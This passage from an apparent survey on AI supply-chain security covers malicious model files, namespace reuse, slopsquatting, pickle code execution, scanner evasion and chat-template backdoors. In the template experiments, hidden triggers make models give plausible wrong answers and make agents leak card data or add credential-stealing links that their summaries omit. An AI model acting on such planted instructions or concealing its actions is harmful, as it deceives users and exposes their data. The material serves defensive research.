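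*js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend* (Satou, 2026) describes how the operator of a malicious npm package stored malware on Hugging Face and later used private datasets there to hold the data it stole. This case is easier to misclassify because the victims did install a malicious component, but it came from npm, and Hugging Face was used only for storage.

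A backdoored component is something the victim downloads to build or run an application. The fake Privacy Filter meets this definition even if its weights were harmless, because users installed the repository as a model and the repository included the malicious script. The cheat and phishing pages do not meet it. JFrog also found 201 model repositories in the cheat campaign, but some were empty and others held only spoofed pages, so they were hardly components either.

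Counting Spaces as well as models makes a large difference to the statistics. Düzgün's scan of Hugging Face found five malicious models. Adding the malicious Spaces reported by JFrog would raise the total to more than 3,500, nearly all of them aimed at gamers.

### Lookalike names

Open-OSS used OpenAI's model name under a different account name. An attacker can imitate the account name as well. Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* warned about organisation accounts on Hugging Face with names similar or identical to those of known companies, a trick already used to spread malware on PyPI and npm.

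The reported figure of 1,574 lookalike models on Hugging Face comes from *Exploring Typo Squatting Threats in the Hugging Face Ecosystem* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, Internetware 2025). A lookalike is not necessarily an attack. Volunteers who compress or fine-tune a model usually keep most of its name so that others can find it, and a student's practice copy may have exactly the same name as the original. Someone has to examine a lookalike's files to show that it is malicious.

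### Abandoned model names

An attacker can sometimes get the exact name of an existing model. When an author deletes a Hugging Face account, its name becomes available again. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025), from Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed that a stranger could register the account name, upload a different model under the old model's name and receive the requests meant for the original.

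A simple deletion gives users some warning, because their programs stop working until the attacker recreates the model. A change of ownership can be more dangerous. Suppose a large company buys a start-up and moves the start-up's models to its own account. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old names to the new ones, so existing programs keep working and nobody has a reason to update them. If the company later deletes the start-up's account, an attacker can register it and upload models under the old names. The redirect then stops working, and the programs download the attacker's models without any error.

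Saraf and Balassiano tested the attack on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud services whose catalogues let customers deploy models from Hugging Face. Both catalogues listed models whose authors had deleted their accounts. Vertex AI still marked some of these models as verified, but the label meant only that they were fit to deploy and did not cover who now owned the account name. For each service, the researchers registered an abandoned account name and uploaded a model containing a reverse shell. When the service deployed the model, they gained access to the environment where it ran.

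Their access was limited. On Vertex AI they reached a container, an isolated environment with few permissions in the rest of Google's cloud. On Azure they got the permissions of the deployed model's endpoint, which they describe as a first way into the customer's environment. They removed both backdoors afterwards.

The researchers also found thousands of GitHub projects, some of them popular, that referred to models under names anyone could register. Google's data science site Kaggle offered several such models too. The tests showed that the method worked against large companies, but Saraf and Balassiano report no case of criminals using it.

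Google learned of the problem in February 2025 and began scanning daily for models without an owner, which Vertex AI then blocks from deployment. Saraf and Balassiano describe no similar change at Microsoft, and wrote in September 2025 that the underlying problem remained.

Users can protect themselves by pinning the model to an exact revision. Hugging Face identifies each revision by a hash that depends on its contents and history, so an attacker who recreates the repository can't simply reuse the old identifier. A program that requests the pinned revision stops with an error instead of loading the replacement. Keeping a checked copy on their own servers also protects them.

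Model namespace reuse isn't a new idea. In Hackread's *Model Namespace Reuse Flaw Hijacks AI Models on Google and Microsoft Platforms*, Garrett Calpouzos of Sonatype called it "repo-jacking by another name" and said that some other platforms put placeholder packages under vacated names to keep attackers out.

### Public packages that replace private ones

Besides taking over abandoned names, an attacker can claim a name that a project uses but never registered publicly. In December 2022, PyTorch's nightly builds, the test versions published between stable releases, needed a package named torchtriton, which PyTorch distributed from its own server. Somebody else uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI.

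People installing the nightly build on Linux used pip, Python's standard installer, which could look for packages in both places. PyTorch explained on 31 December that pip gave PyPI precedence by default, so between 25 and 30 December it installed the stranger's package. The users had followed the project's normal instructions and had not chosen anything from an unknown publisher. Security researchers call this method dependency confusion, and it had been publicly known since 2021.

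When a program explicitly loaded the package, a hidden file collected the machine's name, the user's name and the environment variables, where developers often keep keys. It also read the user's SSH keys, which give access to other computers, and up to 1,000 other files from the home directory. It sent all of this as encrypted DNS queries, the kind of request that normally looks up a website's address. Installing the package alone did not trigger the theft, and PyTorch did not load it by default. Users of the stable releases were unaffected.

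PyTorch renamed the dependency to pytorch-triton and registered a placeholder on PyPI to prevent a repeat. It also withdrew the nightly packages that relied on the old name.

Wiz (2022) records that the uploader denied any malicious intent and claimed to have deleted the data. This may be true, but victims could not check and still had to replace their keys. The uploader copied private keys, although a researcher could have shown that the attack worked by collecting little more than each machine's name.

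### Package names that models invent

Coding models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. If an attacker has registered the invented name on PyPI or npm, a developer who follows the recommendation installs the attacker's code. The attacker needs no contact with the developer or with the company that made the model.

*slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025) traces the method's name, slopsquatting, to a conversation in April 2025 about registry logs. When someone tries to install a package that doesn't exist, the registry records the failed request, so its logs show which invented names would be most useful to an attacker. Attackers can't normally read those logs, but they can ask a model thousands of programming questions and record the package names it makes up.

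*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen et al., 2025) was the first large measurement of how often models name packages that don't exist. Spracklen and colleagues generated 576,000 pieces of code with 16 models and checked the packages in the code against lists of real ones. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. In total, the models invented 205,474 different names.

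An attacker can only exploit an invented name if models repeat it. When the researchers asked the models the same questions ten times, 43% of the invented names appeared every time, so an attacker could predict many of them and register them in advance.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same questions to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they named did not exist. The rate was about the same for the best commercial models of 2024, so it had barely changed among the best models in two years, even though models had improved at coding. The gap between open and commercial models had closed, though only one of the five was open. Earlier versions of the paper gave higher rates, which Churilov corrected in November 2026 after checking the names against the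 live registries.

All five models invented 104 of the same package names. A malicious package registered under one of these names could reach users of every model tested. Outsiders can't register all of the names, though. Four of the 16 shared npm names belong to a section of the registry that only one organisation can use, and PyPI also prohibits some names. Churilov estimates that a survey of this size costs an attacker about $1,160, and registering the names is free.

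Small models that people run on their own computers do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, some with fewer than two billion parameters, and found that 24.7% of the Python packages they named did not exist. Giving the models retrieved information before they answered reduced this to 11.5%.

Checking that a package exists is only a partial defence, because a successful attacker has already created it. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) tested local coding models with 300 prompts and a detector for suspicious names. Half of the names the detector flagged were already on PyPI, as poor-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. Their poor quality doesn't prove that they were malicious, but because they were on PyPI, the installer would have fetched them without an error.

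It is less clear how often attackers exploit this. Bar Lanyado, who documented the problem at Lasso Security in 2023, uploaded an empty package under an invented name, huggingface-cli, and it had more than 30,000 downloads in three months. Automated systems also download new packages, so fewer developers than that probably downloaded it, but the experiment suggests that people install packages that models recommend.

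Churilov has better evidence about attackers, partly because the list of shared names was accidentally public from 30 April to 7 November 2026. In about six months, strangers registered one of the 104 names on the list and 24 of 2,178 invented names that had stayed private, or about 1% of each group. Publication made no visible difference, but the groups were too small for the comparison to reliably detect a rise of less than roughly tenfold.

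At least one of the 25 new packages contained malware. Churilov did not inspect 22 of the others, and some of those may belong to researchers or defenders who wanted to stop criminals from registering the names. The models also recommended at least 23 names of packages that the registries had previously removed as malware. Slopsquatting takes little effort and does happen, but there is no public evidence of a campaign on the scale of the attacks on LiteLLM or Mastra.

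### What a signature proves

Digital signatures can stop some of these substitutions. *Sentry* (2025) describes the basic method. The publisher's software computes a hash of the model, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes, and signs the hash with a private key. A user's software recomputes the hash and checks the signature with the matching public key.

Publishers have often found such keys hard to manage. Sigstore, a signing system that PyPI and npm have adopted, removes much of this work. According to *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025), the publisher logs in with an existing account, such as a GitHub or Google account, and receives a short-lived certificate. The signature ties the file to that account, and the publisher has no permanent key to lose.

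A valid signature proves that a file has not changed since somebody with control of a particular key or account signed it, but not that the signer is honest or the file is safe. Open-OSS could have validly signed its fake Privacy Filter. An attacker who takes over a trusted publisher's account may be able to sign malware in the publisher's name.

Signatures are most useful when the user's software is already set to expect a particular signer. A program that accepted a model only with its original author's signature would have rejected a stranger's replacement uploaded under an abandoned name. The same check on torchtriton would have exposed the malicious package on PyPI. The check can't help with a name that a coding model has just invented, because that name has no rightful publisher.

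A signature also protects only the files it covers. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) notes that publishers commonly sign the weights but not the templates and settings files that come with them. An attacker can then change how the model behaves by editing those files, and the signature on the weights stays valid. Signing the whole release and checking it each time the model runs would prevent the attack in that paper, but open model hubs rarely do this.

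*An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed commits in only 132 of 63,182 model repositories on the Hugging Face hub, or 0.21%. Only two verified organisations had any such repositories. The hub has grown about fiftyfold since then, so the share may have changed.

Ordinary software developers also sign few of their commits, but more than Hugging Face users do. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) found that 9.65% of commits in a selection of projects were correctly signed, excluding those that GitHub signs automatically. The real gap is probably wider than the two percentages suggest, because the Hugging Face figure includes any repository with at least one signed commit.

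The few signatures on Hugging Face were also hard to check independently. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) notes that the hub did not publish its users' public keys. The researchers found few of those keys elsewhere, so they had to rely on Hugging Face's own website for whether a signature was valid.

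## Model files that run code when loaded

A program has to load a model before using it, and if the model is a pickle file, loading it can run an attacker's commands.

### How a pickle file rebuilds a model

Pickle, which comes with Python, saves the objects in a program's memory to a file so that another program can rebuild them later. For a number or a list of words, the file only has to hold the values. But a trained model contains many objects of types defined by a machine-learning library, and Python may have to call that library's functions to recreate them.

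A pickle file is a list of instructions. Kellas and colleagues describe how Python carries them out in order, keeping intermediate results on a stack, a pile of values that each instruction can add to or remove from. To rebuild an object, one instruction names a function, which Python imports. Other instructions put the function's inputs on the stack, and another calls the function and puts the result on the stack for later instructions to use. At the end, Python returns the object on top of the stack to the program. This object is the finished model.

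In a legitimate file, the function might read a block of weights and arrange them in a table. But the file can name almost any function on the machine, including those that run operating-system commands. An attacker names one of these and gives it a command as input. Python then runs the command with the permissions of whoever is loading the file. The remaining instructions can still rebuild a working model, so the user may notice nothing.

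The attack works because the file format is designed to call functions, so it doesn't require a bug in Python. Kellas and colleagues cite public warnings about the attack going back to 2011.

### Why developers kept the format

Pickle can save almost any Python object, so researchers can save a new kind of model without first designing a file format for it. PyTorch, the main library for building models, adopted pickle, and many models and tools came to depend on it. Converting old models to another format takes work and sometimes causes compatibility problems. According to the security company ReversingLabs, Hugging Face chose to allow pickle files and try to make them safer, rather than ban them or do nothing.

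In March 2025, 44.9% of the 16,661 popular repositories that Kellas and colleagues examined contained a pickle model. About a fifth of models came only as pickle files, including 29 of the 100 most downloaded. Even when a company publishes a model in a safer format, people who fine-tune it may add a pickle file that records their training settings.

New projects use pickle much less. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, examined 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle models in 9.3% of them. The earlier figure covers repositories of every age, so the two are not directly comparable. Together they suggest that most new publishers have moved to other formats, while many older pickle files remain in use. Some new pickle models are also very popular, including one from OpenAI that had 7.2 million downloads a month.

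### Python code from the repository

A publisher's Python code can also run during loading if the user turns on the `trust_remote_code` option. Libraries that load models, such as Hugging Face's transformers, already contain the code for common model designs, so only an unusual design needs code from the model's repository.

This code is easier to inspect than a pickle file because it is ordinary Python text, and transformers runs it only if the user allows it. But users can give permission without reading the code. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) cautions that a hub's reputation or a high download count may lead people to overlook warnings, and that some users disable security checks for convenience. The permission also covers code the publisher adds later, unless the user pins the repository to one revision.

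### The counts of 2024 and 2025

The best-known counts of dangerous model files come from companies that sell scanners. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that Protect AI had used its free scanner, ModelScan, on more than 400,000 models. Protect AI's *Taking Security at Face Value* reports that 3,354 of these models used functions that could run arbitrary code, and that Hugging Face's own scans had not marked 1,347 of those as unsafe.

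Hugging Face missed many of these files because its scanner looked for dangerous functions only in pickle files. ModelScan also checked other formats, including the Keras library's, which lets a model contain Python code in a Lambda layer. In one Keras model, supposedly for judging the sentiment of a text, this code downloaded and ran a program.

OODA Loop, summarising a Forbes article of October 2024, says that Protect AI found over 3,000 "malicious files", which is probably the same count described in stronger terms. The summary also describes a clearer attack, in which a fake model published under the name of the genetic testing company 23andMe had thousands of downloads before anyone spotted it. Its hidden code searched for passwords to Amazon's cloud service.

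JFrog's count for 2024 is smaller because the company tried to leave out false alarms. JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* reported around 100 models with "real, harmful payloads". *Some Models Pose Security Risk* says about 20% of the flagged models opened a reverse shell and 95% were PyTorch models. According to an Ars Technica article reposted by the security site HITB (2024), most of the models appeared to be harmless demonstrations by researchers or curious users, and JFrog called only 10 "truly malicious".

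JFrog also tried to learn why someone had planted one group of reverse shells. It filled an isolated computer with fake passwords and programs a data scientist would use, then connected it to the attacker's server. The connection ended after a day, during which the operator sent no commands. The operator may have been a researcher, as JFrog suspected, or may have recognised the trap.

Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025) reported 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious issues" in 51,700 models, about fifteen times as many models as in January 2024. The increase doesn't show that attacks grew by the same factor, because the company had scanned far more files and added new kinds of check, and it flags the ability to run code regardless of the publisher's intent.

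Qin and colleagues inspected 706 popular pickle models from the year to June 2026: all 21 that Hugging Face had labelled unsafe and 685 for which it had no scan result. None was malicious. They didn't inspect the thousands of files that Hugging Face had labelled safe or marked for caution, and an attacker's upload may disappear long before it becomes popular. Still, the result suggests that an "unsafe" label on a popular model is more likely to be a false alarm than a sign of an attack.

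### From nullifAI to the LoRA files

On 6 February 2025, ReversingLabs (2025) announced that it had found two malicious models on Hugging Face and named the attack method nullifAI. Both models opened a reverse shell to a fixed internet address when loaded. Hugging Face's scanner, PickleScan, had not flagged either. ReversingLabs found them because its own product looks for model files that can start other programs or open network connections.

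The publisher had compressed the files in an unusual way, which probably kept PickleScan from reading them. The instructions inside were also damaged just after the malicious part. At the time, PickleScan checked whether a pickle file was valid before looking for dangerous functions, so a damaged file produced an error but no warning. Python carries out each instruction as it reaches it, so it runs the attacker's command before it reaches the damage and stops. ReversingLabs confirmed this with two harmless files of its own, one of them damaged. Both wrote a text file to the disk when loaded, but PickleScan warned only about the undamaged one.

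The nullifAI models were probably an experiment. Their names did not imitate any known model, and they were compressed in an unusual format, so a victim would have had to unpack them before PyTorch's standard loading function could open them. Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours of the report and changed PickleScan to detect threats in damaged files.

*Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a model uploaded on 27 March 2026. The repository's settings file identified it as a Qwen2 language model so that the usual loading command would accept it. Instead of a language model, the repository contained a 10.2 KB pickle file that opened a reverse shell to a rented server in Singapore. The report estimates that a genuine model with the same settings would have needed about 300 MB.

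Every scanner on the hub either showed "No issue" or had not finished, although the attacker's command was readable in the file as plain text. The attacker had used an old PyTorch file format that PyTorch still opens but the scanners did not read properly. Academic researchers had already described this weakness, and according to the report, this was probably its first use against real users. Qin and colleagues later tested three scanners, PickleScan, ModelScan and Fickling, on seven files that exploited similar mismatches, and none of the scanners could analyse any of the files.

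The fake Qwen2 model, LQCTestingSpace/lqc_model, had 108 downloads in three days. Its name was unlikely to attract anyone looking for Qwen, and automated systems may account for some of the downloads. The attacker uploaded several versions over two days, apparently to adjust the attack. Hugging Face removed the model after the report, which identifies no victims.

In *Malicious ML Model Report*, Ali (2026) reported two more files to Hugging Face on 5 May. The files were presented as LoRA weights, small sets of extra numbers that adapt a larger model to a task. Ali found them during an automated scan of new uploads, which loaded them in a controlled environment and recorded what they did. When loaded, the files ran commands to identify the user and the computer, read system files, collected environment variables and connected to several outside addresses. This could have exposed any keys stored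 in those variables.

The repository was called test-lora-weights and may have been a researcher's demonstration of an attack, which might also collect user and machine names. Collecting environment variables is harder to justify for a demonstration, though Ali describes data theft as possible, not proven. Hugging Face had already flagged the files as unsafe when Ali reported them, but anyone could still download them.

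*From .pth to p0wned*, by the security company Rapid7, last updated in July 2026, describes a more complete attack without giving a date for it. Rapid7 found the files while searching for malicious pickles, and Hugging Face was already showing a warning about them. The smallest were 495 bytes. When loaded, the files downloaded further instructions, which installed a program for controlling Linux machines remotely. Another file fetched that program from the same Hugging Face account, so Hugging Face hosted both the model and the malware. The program was built with VShell, a tool made for security testers that attackers now use too.

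### Why lists of forbidden functions stay incomplete

Most scanners classify a pickle file by the names of the functions it uses. ModelScan checks these names against a list of forbidden functions, and PickleScan uses both a forbidden list and a safe list.

A list of forbidden functions can't be complete, because a pickle file can call functions from any library on the victim's machine, and developers keep publishing new libraries. Many harmless-looking functions also open a second file or call another function of the programmer's choice, and an attacker can use them to reach a forbidden function indirectly. To block every attack, the scanner's developers would have to work out everything an attacker could do with every function, alone or in combination.

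Kellas and colleagues tested ModelScan on 84 files they classed as malicious, and it missed nine. Five of those used functions that were not on its list, and three loaded further instructions that a scan of the original file could not detect. Watching what a file does when it loads avoids some of these problems but requires a list of suspicious actions. ModelTracer, a tool that works this way, missed 40 of the 84 files. Its list covered actions such as starting a program or connecting to a network, but not reading or writing files.

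Making the list longer catches more attacks but also flags more harmless models. For example, an attacker can reach a forbidden function through `getattr`, a common Python function that looks up part of an object by name. But many models in the YOLO family, which recognise objects in images, also use `getattr` to rebuild their parts. Most of the 21 harmless models that Hugging Face had labelled unsafe were YOLO models of this kind.

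### Loaders that refuse everything else

A loader can instead allow a short list of functions and refuse all others. This blocks an attacker's function even if no one has seen it in an attack. PyTorch introduced a loader like this in version 1.13 and made it the default in version 2.6. It allows only the functions PyTorch's developers consider necessary for rebuilding weights.

The restriction also blocks legitimate models that need functions not on the allowed list. Kellas and colleagues sampled 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle models, and 15.4% contained at least one model that PyTorch's restricted loader would block. Those repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month. Users can add functions to the list, but they have to decide for themselves which ones are safe. Some library developers turn the restriction off. The developers of Flair, a library for analysing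 text, did this to keep their users' models working, so a Flair user with an up-to-date copy of PyTorch can still load pickle files without protection.

PickleBall, the tool that Kellas and colleagues built, makes a separate list for each library of the object types and functions that Python needs to rebuild a model. It finds them by starting with the library's own definition of the model that the user expects to load and following the source code from there. This takes about 14 seconds for a typical library, and users need a new list only when the library changes. If a file refers to something that isn't on the list, PickleBall substitutes a placeholder and raises an error only if the program tries to use the placeholder. Many models can therefore load even if they contain leftover training records that the list doesn't cover.

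In a test on 252 harmless models from 16 libraries, PickleBall loaded 79.8%, compared with 62.3% for PyTorch's restricted loader. Both blocked all 84 malicious files. PickleBall's advantage came from a few libraries, such as Flair, where it loaded 17 of 18 models and PyTorch's loader loaded none. PickleBall loaded only 15 of 51 models from the newer YOLO library. Many of these failures occurred because the model files and the library used different names for the same component.

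Four-fifths is probably too low for people to leave PickleBall on, since someone whose model fails to load will be tempted to turn the protection off. The researchers also had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand before PickleBall could analyse them properly.

The perfect score against malicious files has limits too. Apart from two files that the researchers made, the test covered only known attacks. An attacker who knows which functions PickleBall allows might find a harmful way to combine them. Kellas and colleagues know of no such attack but do not rule one out. Qin and colleagues also examined one of the 84 malicious files, ran it in isolation and concluded that it was harmless, so the test may have included only 83 real attacks.

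### DITTO

DITTO, the scanner that Qin and colleagues built, checks both which functions a file uses and how it uses them. It finds the pickle instructions with the same loading software that the user has, which avoids the mismatch that hid the fake Qwen2 model. It then follows the instructions step by step, recording the risky ones instead of running them. Finally, it asks a language model whether the steps that matter for security fit the normal rebuilding of a model. DITTO can therefore accept a file that uses `getattr` to find part of an image-recognition model and reject one that uses the same function to run a system command.

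Qin and colleagues tested DITTO on 959 harmless and 92 malicious models. It missed no attacks in three runs and raised an average of seven false alarms per run. The other scanners made more errors. The rates below exclude files that a scanner failed to analyse.

| Defence | Tested by | Malicious files missed | Harmless files flagged or blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Kellas and colleagues | 9 of 84 | 16 of 252 |
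| PyTorch's restricted loader | Kellas and colleagues | 0 of 84 | 95 of 252 |
| PickleBall | Kellas and colleagues | 0 of 84 | 51 of 252 |
| ModelScan | Qin and colleagues | 8.4%; could not analyse about a fifth of all files | 4.9% |
| PickleScan | Qin and colleagues | 0% | 28.7% |
| Fickling | Qin and colleagues | 1.2% | 99.5% |
| DITTO | Qin and colleagues | 0 of 92 | About 7 of 959 |

Qin and colleagues found 9,544 pickle models in the popular repositories they surveyed. At the false-alarm rates in the table, PickleScan would wrongly flag roughly 2,700 of them. DITTO would wrongly flag about 70, few enough for a small team to check by hand. DITTO takes about four seconds per file, compared with about a fifth of a second for the other scanners, but the reduction in false alarms is worth the extra time.

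DITTO's results depend heavily on its language model. The main test used DeepSeek V4 Flash. With GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files. Those were mostly demonstrations that used a system command to do something harmless, such as printing a message, so the misses were partly a matter of what counts as malicious. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, DITTO made no errors. In seven of the standard version's 20 false alarms across the three runs, the language model's output explained why a file was harmless and then labeled it malicious.

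An attacker could also put text in the file to mislead the language model, which is a form of prompt injection. Qin and colleagues tested this by hiding an attack among more than 800 harmless steps, with a note saying that the steps were routine and that warnings should be ignored. DITTO still caught the attack, but the researchers describe the test as preliminary, and an attacker could try many notes. DITTO can also use the wrong loading software. By default it chooses based on the file's extension, so it can overlook an uncommon format unless the user names the right loader.

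### Safetensors

The simplest defence is a format that can't call functions, such as safetensors, which Hugging Face released in September 2022. A safetensors file holds the weights and a description of how to arrange them. A program only has to read the numbers into memory, so the weights don't need scanners or lists of allowed functions. Independent security audits have supported the format's safety, and the developers of leading open-weight models such as Llama 4, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 have published their weights in it.

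Many publishers keep a pickle copy alongside the safetensors version for older software. In March 2025, repositories with both formats had 1.7 billion downloads a month. The safetensors copy does not protect users whose programs load the pickle one.

Converting the old file also requires opening it. Hugging Face offered a service that converted PyTorch models to safetensors and proposed the new version to the repository's owner. Security Boulevard's *Security Vulnerabilities Popping Up on Hugging Face’s AI Platform* (2024) reports that researchers gave a malicious PyTorch file to a local copy of this service and showed that an attacker could hijack it. An attacker in control of the real service might have proposed altered models to many publishers under Hugging Face's name. The researchers did not attack the live service, and they warned Hugging Face before publishing.

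Safetensors protects only the file that holds the weights. A repository can include a safetensors file along with malicious Python code that runs when a user turns on `trust_remote_code`. A tampered chat template works with weights in any format, and a backdoor trained into the weights survives conversion to safetensors because the weight values stay the same.

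## Instructions hidden in chat templates and settings files

The safetensors format keeps an attacker's code out of the weights file, but the model still needs a chat template, which is also a program. GGUF stores the template in the same file as the weights. Düzgün notes that safetensors and PyTorch models have the same kind of template in a separate file. In both cases, the software that runs the model applies the template automatically, and few users read it.

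### What a template does on each request

A language model processes a conversation as one long sequence of text, so the text needs markers to show where the user's message ends and the model's previous reply begins. The developer chose these markers during training, and the model works badly with different ones.

The template adds these markers. Each time the user sends a message, the software gives the template the whole conversation as a list, with every entry labelled as coming from the user, the model or the system. System entries hold standing instructions from whoever set up the application, and developers train models to give them priority. The template puts the right markers around each entry and joins everything into one text, which the model reads before writing its reply.

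A fixed pattern would be enough for plain conversation, but many models also call tools, accept images or reason at length before answering, and each of these needs a different layout. Most template authors therefore use Jinja2, a language with conditions and loops, and some templates run to hundreds of lines. The conditions that check whether a conversation includes tools can also check for a particular word.

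Suppose a public library uses an open-weight model to answer visitors' questions, and the system entry correctly lists the closing time as six o'clock. Somebody then adds a rule to the chat template that inserts a second system entry, which visitors don't see, whenever the latest message contains the word "umbrella". The second entry gives today's closing time as noon. Visitors who ask when the library closes still get the correct answer, but one who asks whether there is still time to collect a forgotten umbrella is told that the library closes at noon.

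The weights are identical in both cases, so comparing them with the original developer's weights would reveal nothing. A librarian could test the model with a hundred questions and find no fault, unless one of them mentioned an umbrella. The attacker created this behavioural backdoor, with "umbrella" as its trigger, by adding one condition to a text file, which required no training and no powerful computer.

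### The experiment on 18 models

Pillar Security (2025), which sells protection for AI systems, described this attack in July. In June, it had reported the attack to Hugging Face and to LM Studio, a program for running models on a personal computer. According to Pillar, neither classed the problem as a vulnerability in its own platform, which left users to vet the models they download.

Fogel (2026) acknowledges in *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation* that Pillar had tried the attack on only one model. Pillar's researchers then worked with Fujitsu on a much larger test, published in February 2026 and later extended to agents. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) assume that the attacker downloads a legitimate GGUF model, changes its template and publishes the altered copy, which anyone with a free account on a model hub can do. The attacker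 cannot change the weights or the training data and has no access to the victim's computer.

The researchers tested 18 models from seven families, the largest with 72 billion parameters. They asked each model 500 factual questions using the original and the altered template, each with and without the trigger. The trigger was a polite phrase that people might well add to a question themselves. When it appeared, the altered template inserted an instruction to give plausible but wrong answers.

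| Model family | Accuracy with the original template | Accuracy with the altered template and the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 89.4% | 9.2% |
| GPT-OSS | 75.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen | 91.4% | 25.3% |
| Mistral | 85.7% | 16.1% |
| Aya Expanse | 95.2% | 6.6% |
| Gemma | 92.7% | 7.1% |
| Phi | 88.6% | 19.5% |
| Overall average | 89.6% | 14.8% |

Many of the wrong answers sounded reasonable. When asked what Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become, one model correctly answered a priest under normal conditions, but answered a doctor when the trigger was present. A reader who didn't know the answer would have no reason to doubt either.

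Neither the trigger nor the altered template changed accuracy much on its own. The average change was 1.7 percentage points, and 6 points for GPT-OSS. This is expected, because without the trigger the altered template produces exactly the same text as the original.

In a second task, the hidden instruction told the model to include a web address the attacker had chosen. Models did so in about 90% of answers when told to make the address visible, 81% when told to hide it in a comment and 67% when told to encode it. No model produced the address without the trigger.

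The researchers also repeated the tests on four inference engines, the programs that load and run models: llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang. They used only three of the 18 models for this, all fairly small, and the results differed by less than 5% on average. The engine should matter little, since each one applies the template before the model runs.

These results are in one sense unsurprising, because the experiment mainly measures whether models obey their system instructions, and a model that ignored them would be of little use. Models that scored higher on following instructions were also easier to attack, although Fogel and colleagues don't claim to have shown that one causes the other. If the pattern holds, better models won't solve the problem by themselves.

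### Templates that redirect agents

An agent can act on a hidden instruction as well as repeat it. In the extended study, the researchers gave a shopping agent an altered model and asked it to buy two items from a mock shop. When the agent reached the payment page, the template added an instruction to send the customer's name, address and card details to the researchers' server. The agent did so in all four trials that reached this page, then completed the purchase as usual. It sent nothing in three other trials that did not reach it.

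In another demonstration, a coding agent built a web application. When the developer used a common phrase to ask for a finished version, the agent also added a link to the researchers' script. The script ran in the browser of anyone who opened the application, and it copied their login data. The agent did not mention the link in its summary. The researchers ran this test five times with the trigger phrase and five times without it.

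These numbers are small, but the team also ran 3,868 trials on two standard test collections for agents. In AgentDojo, which tests agents on tasks such as banking and travel booking, the hidden instruction succeeded in 69% of attempts with GPT-OSS-20B, 61% with Mistral-8B and 19% with Qwen3-8B. Without the trigger, the rate never exceeded 0.8%. Qwen's reasoning often covered only the user's task or reached the output limit before it was complete, so its lower rate does not mean that it detected the attack.

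The researchers say the backdoor bypassed every defence they tested. One defence did reduce the attack's success rate on the other collection, Agent Security Bench, from 83% to 36% for Mistral-8B, but the agent then failed all its legitimate tasks. All the defences worked by changing the prompt, for example by marking which parts came from an outside source. An instruction in the system entry gets past them because it does not look like outside text.

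The study did not test controls on the agent's actions. A rule that let the shopping agent contact only the shop's site would have blocked the theft, wherever the instruction came from. The study is therefore strong evidence against relying on prompt filters, but weaker evidence that template backdoors are hard to contain.

### Why the hub's scans found nothing

The researchers uploaded several altered models to Hugging Face, and its scans flagged none of them. They published a screenshot showing a completed scan with no warning for one of the models, a version of Microsoft's Phi-4, and then removed the models.

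The scanners checked for threats such as known malware and the dangerous function calls that attackers put in pickle files. An altered template contains neither. It is text that uses ordinary Jinja2 features, and only the instructions in it are harmful. To detect the attack, a scanner would have to judge whether an instruction belongs in a template.

### Tokenizers

The tokenizer is another file that can change a model's output without changing the model's weights. It holds a table that assigns a number to each word or part of a word. The software uses this table to turn the user's text into numbers for the model, and to turn the numbers the model produces back into text.

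In May 2026, HiddenLayer drew attention to tampering with tokenizer files, which contain the table used to convert a model's numerical output into text. If someone edits the entry for "left" so that its number is converted to "right", the model may output the correct number for "left" in directions to the station, but the user reads "right". With an agent, the altered text might be part of a web address or a command, so the agent could contact the wrong site even though the model's output was correct.

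A plain change to the table is cruder than a template because it has no conditions and affects every use of the entry. An attacker who changed a common word would soon be noticed, so they would need text that matters to the target and rarely appears elsewhere. Such a change is also fairly easy to find by comparing the table with the original developer's, though people who fine-tune models sometimes have good reasons to add entries.

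### Searches for altered templates

The experiment showed that the attack worked but not whether anyone was using it. In January 2026, Splunk looked for real cases by checking the templates of the roughly 157,000 GGUF models then on Hugging Face. Most publishers reuse a standard template, so after removing duplicates the company had only about 50 templates it thought worth reading. It found no malicious ones.

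Splunk also compared the template shown in each repository's public information with the one inside the model file. A difference is a useful warning because Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* had shown that a repository can display a clean template while users download a different one. Splunk found differences, but most had innocent explanations, such as a publisher adapting the model to different software.

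To save time, Splunk downloaded only about the first 20 MB of each file, which contains the template. This was sensible for a survey of templates, but it would have missed anything at the end of a file.

*Canary*, a tool that checks GGUF templates without running them, however, found 24 malicious templates among 185,000 models, according to its developer. The tool's PyPI page says these 24 try to run code on the user's machine through the old flaw in llama-cpp-python. Some of them may be researchers' demonstrations. Canary also flagged four repositories whose templates changed the model's answers under certain conditions, but the developer classed all four as tests or research. The developer reports zero false positives based on their own review of the flagged templates, which doesn't measure how many attacks the tool missed.

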